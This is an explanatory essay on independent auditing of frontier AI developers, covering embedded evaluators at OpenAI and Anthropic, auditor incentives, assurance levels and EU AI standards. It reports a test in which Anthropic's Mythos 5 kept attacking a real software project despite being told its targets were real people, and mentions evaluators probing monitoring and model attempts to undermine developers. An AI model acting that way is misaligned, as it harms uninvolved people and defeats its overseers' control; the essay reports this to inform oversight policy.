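- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind so far, setting its own priorities within the agreed access. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
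- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and correct models during training. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is the fourth assessor.

Apollo's work is the clearest example of matching an evaluator's access to the claims it assesses. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and access to researchers who can explain them. Apollo could not examine the first or third claim properly through a public interface.

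Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo can see the gap in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If Apollo has no access to the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can only say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a mistaken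 remark published as fact, but it also lets the company keep a true remark out of the report if Apollo cannot establish it independently.

Apollo can also speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a serious concern may hesitate to raise it if the company will learn about the conversation first. In October, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

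Critics argued that these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors appeared to have real permission to talk to employees, and none could read the internal messages where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

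The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read the company's messages would not have ordinary employee access. Mowshowitz agrees, but also thinks the organisations are credible and the investigations worthwhile. He finds it plausible that the agreements satisfy the looser terms of the White House Accord.

### Secrecy and its cost to readers

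Developers have good reasons to protect some information. Embedded evaluators may overhear conversations or learn how engineers approach a problem, and this knowledge is valuable to a competitor even if nobody writes it down. Publishing some findings could also help criminals, for example if METR described a working method for evading Anthropic's monitoring before Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing some of the evidence that Anthropic shares with evaluators.

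Many protections against leaks do not require cuts to a report. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed laptops, supervised workspaces and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. The researchers argue that, with strong enough restrictions, evaluators could pose less risk to trade secrets than the company's own employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators also discussed having company staff watch evaluators work. That would protect secrets too, but it could discourage employees from speaking openly.

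Some redactions withhold far more useful information from readers than others do. Most readers need to know only how serious a security flaw was, how the evaluator found it, and whether the company has fixed it. A report can usually include this without helping attackers. Trade secrets are harder to handle when they are also the main evidence for a conclusion about risk, as in METR's November report. McCandlish's argument that the details could help other developers move faster is a serious one, given that the report was about the danger of moving fast. But the company making the argument also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and readers cannot tell how much each reason contributed to a particular cut.

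Developers also worry about embarrassment and lawsuits. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and courts could demand evaluators' records too. Charnock and colleagues point out that voluntary assessments expose the developers that agree to them more than those that refuse. This may justify letting the company correct errors and publish a reply, but it doesn't justify cutting an accurate finding because it is embarrassing, since the purpose of the assessment is to find such things.

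Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. Developers would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. These rules would prevent a company from hiding that a problem exists, but readers still could not check evidence that has to remain secret. Checking it would require a second qualified team to see the same evidence and publish its own judgement. A government institute could do this if the company agreed to give it access.

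### Government institutes also depend on access

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models for their governments. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with both, under their earlier names, to check its models for important risks. Neither has a general legal power to demand access, so both institutes, like private evaluators, depend on developers to give them models before release.

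A government institute has some advantages over a non-profit. It can draw on intelligence about real attackers, and it does not need a developer's money. It may also find it easier to keep secrets that a company would not trust to a small organisation. But an institute that publishes a harsh report may still lose access, because it cannot compel the company to provide its next model.

Voluntary access has produced some unflattering findings. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a review by the UK institute and Anthropic of a cybersecurity test in July 2026, in which the model tried to attack a real software project. The test ran without the safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. The institute found that the model kept going even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unconnected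 to the test. Its reasoning often treated them as part of a simulation.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, but it may also behave worse in the real world if it mistakes the real world for a test, as happened here. The institute could identify the mistake because it had the model's reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic also replayed the episode from one point in the transcript and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. An outsider with only the public product could not have repeated this comparison.

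The review appeared on 23 October, about three months after the test. It was a joint publication, so it is not evidence that the institute could have published the same findings over Anthropic's objections.

Governments have other ways to pressure developers. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, which forced the company to suspend access to them until the government lifted the restrictions. The possibility of such controls gives a company a strong reason to cooperate with government testers. But export controls, which restrict who can use a model, do not give an evaluator the right to inspect its training records, interview the staff who built it or publish what they said.

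## Can an auditor chosen by the company be independent?

An auditor can publicly criticise the company that chose it, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report in May 2026. But a company that dislikes an auditor's work can usually choose another auditor next time, and readers can't tell how much that possibility influenced a report. An auditor that refuses payment may still depend on the company in other ways.

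### Money, selection, access and personal ties

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to keep that company happy. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out the crudest arrangement for Apollo's own work, in which the client owes the fee only if the result is favourable. Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from that company's evaluation. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor on a fixed fee may still worry that it will lose the next contract if its report is unfavourable.

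A company's power to select its auditor can undermine the auditor's independence even if somebody else pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks both chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency didn't give a bank the top rating, the bank would go to another, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

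Evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model. METR takes no fees from developers, but worry about future invitations affected some of the drafting of its report with Redwood Research on OpenAI's agents.

Evaluators can have personal ties to developers' staff through friendships, marriages, former jobs and shared beliefs. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found "much cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, who often have similar views about which AI risks matter. An honest evaluator who shares a developer's assumptions may never look for a fault that neither of them expects, however the evaluator is paid.

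### When does it pay to report a fault?

A simple model helps to compare possible reforms. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of how any real auditor behaves.

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault. If the auditor leaves it out of the report, there is a chance *p* that someone exposes the concealment, which would cost the auditor *L* in penalties and lost business. If the auditor reports it, there is a chance *q* that the client hires a different auditor, which would cost the original auditor future work worth *V*. An auditor who cares only about money gains by reporting only if *pL* exceeds *qV*.

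Suppose an auditor expects $3 million in future profit from a client, $1 million from audits and $2 million from consulting. The auditor thinks an unfavourable report has a 40 per cent chance of ending the relationship, so reporting has an expected cost of $1.2 million (0.4 × $3 million). Concealment has a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million, so its expected cost is $0.5 million. Concealment is therefore $700,000 cheaper. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure rose above 12 per cent.

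Each reform in the table starts from these numbers and changes one thing.

| Reform | What changes | *pL* | *qV* | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $0.5m | $1.2m | No |
| An outside fund pays, but the company still chooses | Nothing | $0.5m | $1.2m | No |
| An outside body assigns the auditor | *q* falls to 5% | $0.5m | $0.15m | Yes |
| A second team rechecks a sample of audits | *p* rises to 20% | $2m | $1.2m | Yes |
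| An oversight body can ban dishonest auditors | *L* rises to $30m | $1.5m | $1.2m | Yes |
| Auditors may not sell consulting to audit clients | *V* falls to $1m | $0.5m | $0.4m | Yes, just |

If a fund pays the auditor but the company still chooses who gets the work, the auditor has as much to lose by displeasing the company as it would if the company paid. Reformers who want to stop companies from paying their auditors therefore need to take the choice of auditor away from companies too.

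Secrecy keeps *p* low because, when only the auditor and the company have seen the evidence, hardly anyone else can discover that the auditor ignored part of it.

The model leaves out conscience and professional pride, which are often enough to make people report what they find, and the business that a reputation for strictness might bring from investors or insurers. On the other hand, an auditor can usually understate a fault instead of lying about it, for example by calling a serious weakness "an area for improvement", and outsiders would find that much harder to expose. The model also covers only faults that the auditor has found, so better incentives won't help an auditor who lacks the skill or access to find them.

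### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the best-known experiment on reforms of this kind, which concerned factory pollution in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and send the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

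The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee, set in advance, from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. These visits were called back-checks.
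4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was about 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied.

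The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations, with the largest reductions coming from the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest auditors.

The same AI auditor may likewise report differently depending on who assigns the work, who pays for it and whether anyone checks it. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. A government that copied only the central payment pool could not count on the same result.

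Back-checks would be harder for AI than for chimney emissions, where a second inspector can put a similar instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. The nearest equivalent in AI is Brundage and colleagues' proposal that a second auditor with the same access repeat the audit. But the developer may have changed the model in the meantime, and two competent teams may draw different abilities out of the same model. There is also often no agreed limit to compare the results with. A disagreement between the two teams therefore would not show that one of them had cheated.

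Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified auditors. If there were five developers and only three teams qualified to assess biological risks, each team would know that it would soon audit the same developers again. A spare cybersecurity team would not help, because specialists aren't interchangeable.

The biggest difference is legal. Gujarat's plants had to submit to audits, and the regulator could punish them for excessive pollution. A developer that takes part voluntarily can refuse to admit an auditor it did not choose. If it admits one and the findings are bad, it may face only embarrassment.

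### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that readers need to know how much confidence an audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level requires auditors to have more access, spend more time and rely less on the company's word.

| Level | Duration | What auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
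| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model remotely, read selected documents, interview key staff | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests, remove safeguards, read decision records, interview staff in several departments | Hidden projects, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
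| AAL-3, high | Several years | Monitor continuously, with full access to models and authority to examine any decision | Elaborate deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice, check hardware, use records that reveal tampering | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the two highest levels assumed heavy investment in new technology. Brundage and colleagues also gave very uncertain cost estimates: $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

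The levels differ in the conclusions they allow. An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of remote testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. An auditor would need AAL-3 to say that the company had carried out no large training run in secret.

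Some of the arrangements that began in autumn 2026 resemble AAL-2 because they last for months and include internal records. But OpenAI's limits on Apollo's conversations with staff fit poorly with the broad interviews that AAL-2 requires. AAL-2 auditors must also confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use.

The independence rules also become stricter at higher levels. AAL-1 requires little more than disclosing conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, auditors need several sources of revenue and must wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and at AAL-4, several separately selected teams must reach their own conclusions. So under this scheme, an auditor paid by the developer cannot provide high assurance, however good its access.

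Auditors that specialise in frontier AI will find it difficult to spread their revenue across clients. In other fields, a client typically threatens an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. If clients pay equal fees, an auditor needs at least seven to keep each one below 15 per cent, or eleven to keep each one below 10 per cent. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to buy audits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, and suggest that auditors could also serve other kinds of company.

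### Who audits the auditors?

Assurance levels are of little use if auditors can assign themselves a high level. Brundage and colleagues therefore want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to inspect the firms that audit listed companies.

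The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, accredits auditors and inspects their work. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. A government would have to approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay salaries closer to those in the AI industry. In the incentive model, its inspections would raise *p* and its penalties would raise *L*.

This body could also come under the influence of developers or auditors. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both industries significant representation on its board, and let several governments appoint and remove members. Kalkar and colleagues say it should not conduct evaluations, since it would then have to judge its own work. They would have it inspect a random selection of audits, the most consequential ones, and any that draw credible complaints.

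Creating such a body would take time, and the body would need legal authority to punish anyone. Some American states have begun to designate or register auditors under their own laws. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, investors, insurers and others pay for independent studies of audit quality. A useful study would test whether two auditors with the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

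### Better contracts or a different paymaster?

Evaluators have already written a standard for their own work. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common rules. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the minimum conditions in its first standard, AEF-1:

- At a minimum, evaluators can put open-ended queries to the model. Ideally they can also examine its internal workings.
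- They have enough computing power to repeat tests and explore unexpected results.
- They have enough time for a thorough assessment.
- They control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

Brundage and colleagues say that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also covers disclosing who did the work and any limits on their access and publication. METR's hurried test of OpenAI's o3 in 2025 would have struggled to meet AEF-1's condition on time for testing.

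AEF-1 can improve a single evaluation and help readers spot a weak one. But evaluators wrote the standard for themselves, and it still lets developers choose their evaluator, so a developer could accept every condition this year and hire a more lenient team next year.

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that would stop AI companies from choosing their own evaluators. Companies would pay into a common fund in advance, and a separate administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would help run the fund. A protected part of the money would be reserved for repeat audits, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. This resembles the Gujarat reforms, except that evaluators would be matched to the work by expertise rather than at random.

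Other industries already use similar arrangements. The PCAOB collects compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Companies can also fund oversight voluntarily, but this is less secure. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board relies on the company to add more.

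Brundage and colleagues discuss other sources of money for audits, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in risky settings. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. That reason is weaker for catastrophes whose damage would far exceed what any policy covers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year on alternative ways to pay auditors, but had too little evidence to recommend one. In November, Kalkar and colleagues found that developers still generally choose and pay for their own evaluations.

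A common fund would leave two problems unsolved. Its administrator would have to choose the evaluators, so companies and politicians would have a reason to pressure the administrator. The company being evaluated would also still hold the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues propose binding arbitration for disputes over access, and would let evaluators issue a formal finding of "insufficient evidence". Allowing that finding is a good idea because a company could no longer get a clean report by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain from a compulsory fund, but the fund would also stop evaluators from negotiating directly with their richest clients.

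### Is METR independent of Anthropic?

In a September 2026 post, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, gave METR as an example, and compared the arrangement to government supervisors working inside banks. Four days later, Gyges (2026) answered "No" to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

Gyges objects mainly to METR's personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. The best-known tie is Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Before he joined Anthropic, METR's web page *Holden Karnofsky* listed him as an unpaid adviser and disclosed the marriage. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with ties like these would have to withdraw.

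METR is more financially independent of AI companies than most evaluators. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and takes no compensation for its risk assessments. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier developers' employees. An earlier policy allowed donations from developers' employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. When METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described that policy, she wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

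The online essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* describes the risk that donations from an AI company's staff could become the main income of the groups that oversee it. The current rule partly addresses this risk, but money can also arrive indirectly. Gyges reports that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. How the money reached METR matters less than whether a donor could punish it for criticising Anthropic, and Gyges offers no evidence that any donor has tried to.

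METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens are a substantial gift. Adan and colleagues make a useful distinction in their study between grants and such gifts. They count a charitable grant as money the evaluator controls for the period it covers, but credits from a developer as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the developer can withdraw them. A common fund could buy METR's tokens at the normal price, but not access to an unreleased model that the developer refuses to show.

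Gyges says that METR has about 35 employees and that only a tiny fraction of them evaluate models. That fraction looks like an underestimate, since METR's website lists 25 technical staff and six METR employees are now working inside Anthropic. But Anthropic employs thousands of people, so Gyges is right that METR could observe only a small part of what the company does.

Gyges is also right about the comparison with banks. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access. METR used to be careful not to claim this kind of role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that METR did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight.

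However, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed when the company could have vetoed its work, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that METR was "never meaningfully independent". A reader can reasonably treat METR's reports as honest work by informed people and still want a second opinion from a team with fewer friends at Anthropic.

### The position of a paid firm

A large commercial firm has different weaknesses. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with Accenture, a global consultancy, to create a full-service evaluation practice. They cite the partnership as an example of evaluation that a developer commissions and pays for. Accenture has hundreds of thousands of employees and many other clients, so it could staff a large audit and survive losing one client. Its consultants probably also have fewer social ties to AI safety researchers than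 METR's staff do.

But a firm like Accenture has other ways to earn money from the relationship. Its main business is consulting, which includes helping other companies adopt AI. If a firm audits a developer and also sells services built on that developer's products, an unfavourable report could endanger both kinds of income, so *V* in the incentive model is much larger than the audit fee. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

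A developer could hire a firm like Accenture for work that needs many people, such as checking thousands of access records, and invite a donor-funded group to examine the hardest questions about the model. The two auditors' weaknesses would partly offset each other. But if the developer chose both auditors, it could still replace them.

### Who is missing from the pool?

Dedicated evaluators of frontier AI probably number only a few hundred people, according to Brundage and colleagues. All eight founders of the AI Evaluator Forum are based in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Political mistrust and legal limits on moving data across borders make it hard for foreign teams to do such testing.

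Being invited to take part doesn't necessarily give evaluators much control. In 2025, several governments' AI institutes jointly tested AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, while Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. They found a similar pattern across three joint exercises, where the institutes that led the work also ran the models.

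One study examined twelve projects that evaluated AI in African settings. Teams that designed an evaluation but did not control the computing power, funding and model access it needed never achieved more than partial independence. The study relies on published documents, so it may have missed unrecorded work. But a team can't repeat a test if another institution controls the model and the computers.

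Some of the missing evaluators live much closer to the developers. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the places where AI is used, such as schools and hospitals, and cite a proposal for disabled people to help test AI tools at home and at work. An expert in model behaviour might confirm that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests but miss that a blind user can't operate it.

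Newcomers also face practical barriers. An AAL-1 audit takes hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of work, and an evaluator who publishes an honest but damaging report may fear a lawsuit from the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, and extra training for university researchers who already have many of the technical skills. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their common fund for training and new entrants. These measures would cost money before they produced any audits, but without more auditors, an outside body choosing the auditor would have to pick from much the same teams that developers choose now.

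## Who can examine the bodies that write AI standards?

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against, and committees write most technical standards in closed meetings. Outsiders can often comment on a nearly finished draft and buy the final text, but they generally can't find out who proposed a requirement, who opposed it or who employed the committee members.

The two committees that matter most for AI are SC 42 and JTC 21. SC 42 writes international standards and is shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). JTC 21 writes standards for the EU's AI Act and is shared by CEN and CENELEC. These are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies and committees of 34 European countries.

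### From proposal to publication

Both committees depend on national delegations. Someone who wants to help write a standard on AI risk usually has to join a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which often charges a fee. The national body can then nominate them as an expert. People can also contribute informally. In his slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the leader of one of JTC 21's working groups, asks people to seek a nomination or send him suggestions and papers.

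| Stage | Who takes part | Who votes | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | National bodies; for AI Act standards, the European Commission first makes a request | National bodies | Title, scope and the Commission's request |
| Drafting | Experts whom national bodies nominate; at JTC 21, also Commission observers and some EU-funded groups | Usually nobody, because the working group seeks consensus | Little beyond the project's progress |
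| Enquiry | National bodies, which collect comments from the public | National bodies | The draft, sometimes for a fee |
| Final approval | National bodies | National bodies | Whether the standard passed |
| Publication | The standards bodies | Nobody | The text, usually for a fee |

At ISO and IEC, each participating country has one vote. In the later stages, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. In European votes, larger countries' votes count for more.

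The drafting stage is the hardest to examine. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations that take part. A further rule bars participants from revealing another participant's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the information appears in the official minutes, which the public can't read either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes this rule without the exceptions for consent and the minutes.

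The enquiry gives outsiders their best opportunity to comment on a draft standard. Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country can do so without joining the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). For the draft standard on AI risk management, the Finnish comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July 2026, according to Finland's standards body, SFS (2026). Germany's ran from 11 September to 11 November, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) listed copies of the draft from €173.40.

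CEN and CENELEC shortened the process for some AI standards in October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that passed the enquiry could also be published without a separate final vote, in which national bodies could have rejected the text after seeing how the drafters had dealt with public comments. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned of "serious unintended consequences" and a loss of consensus.

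### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its AI could affect people, audit itself and have its managers review the results. It can then hire a certification body to check its records and interview its staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

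Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under a management-system standard. The certificate means that an outside firm found a working management system in the parts of the company it examined. It doesn't show that Claude will refuse to help someone make a biological weapon, because the standard contains no test for this and no maximum failure rate. Two developers could hold the same certificate and have very different rules about when a model is too dangerous to release.

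The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the AI Act, mainly because of how it treats risk. The Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) explains that ISO uses "risk" to mean risk to the organisation, while the Act is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a recruitment program might wrongly reject qualified applicants who have a disability. The applicants would lose jobs, but the company would face little risk of a lawsuit if they never learned why they were rejected. A company that managed only its own risk could rationally leave the program as it was. ISO/IEC 42001 does require companies to assess effects on people, but it lets them decide how much weight to give those effects.

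An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard. Other experts objected, and the committee agreed to write a European standard instead, reviewing the international text line by line and departing from it where necessary. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. JTC 21 also declined to develop two other standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, jointly with ISO and IEC because of what ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) calls "the specificities of the European context".

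### How a private standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The AI Act uses the same method for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write a standard, assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

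From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. A company may comply in another way, but must then show that its method is good enough. Most providers of high-risk systems may also assess themselves, so a company could check its own product against a standard that its employees helped to write.

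The European Commission is the main public check on this arrangement. In February 2026, it explained how it monitors JTC 21 in answer to questions from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Seven Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission's checklist covers whether a standard leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce its tests. EU governments and the European Parliament can also formally object to a standard after publication. However, the Commission says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law.

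The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The private committees' delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of those rules had been due to apply in August 2026. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies might have wanted delay, but they offered no proof.

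EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to gain legal effect. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records its adoption on 12 July 2026 and its legal effect from 14 October. As of 21 October, the other standards were still in development.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The standard covers the Act's requirement for a quality management system, but a company that follows it gets no presumption that its data are representative or its system accurate. It also doesn't cover general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. The Commission had not requested standards for those models by October 2026, and relies on a code of practice that carries no presumption of conformity.

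### Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice

In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard even though a private organisation had written it. A construction company had claimed that the stone beneath a Dublin building was defective, and an Irish court asked the EU Court about the standard for testing such stone. The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, because the Commission requests the standard, monitors its preparation and gives it legal effect. The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the supplier had broken the contract.

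The second case, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), was about access to standards. According to *Is it really all about the money*, an article on the future of European standards, two organisations that campaign for public access to documents asked the Commission in 2018 for four standards, some of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests. The Court overruled it, finding an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that form part of EU law.

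The Court did not abolish copyright in standards, as CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) notes. Copyright matters to standards bodies because they earn money by selling the texts. In April 2026 the Court went further in a case about cigarette emissions. It ruled that if an EU directive refers to international standards, the people affected must be able to read them free of charge, according to a summary by IBF Solutions. ISO and IEC had already sued the Commission separately over the disclosure of international standards. Free access removes a barrier for readers, but a standards body that loses sales might raise its membership fees, which would make it harder for small organisations to join.

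These rulings do not give the public access to the drafting stage. The Commission argues that the 2024 judgment does not cover a draft, or the minutes of the meetings that produced it, because a draft is not yet part of EU law. By the time the Court's reasoning applies, the committee has settled the text. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, notes that the Court has not decided whether the public may see agendas, minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman is investigating after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, and a case page from 19 October showed no outcome.

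### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own. It searched LinkedIn for people who said they were on the committee, added people others had clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference profiles and similar pages.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
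| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Of the 143 people, 55 per cent came from corporations or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The count has serious gaps. The Commission replied in January 2025 that it could see more than 200 registered experts, so the campaigners had found no more than about 72 per cent of them. If none of the missing experts worked for companies or consultancies, the share who did would fall to 39 per cent or less. That is unlikely, but the sample alone cannot prove a majority. There is also a fairly obvious reason to expect bias in who reports their membership online, since consultants can win clients by advertising that they help to write the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no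 reason to expect such bias.

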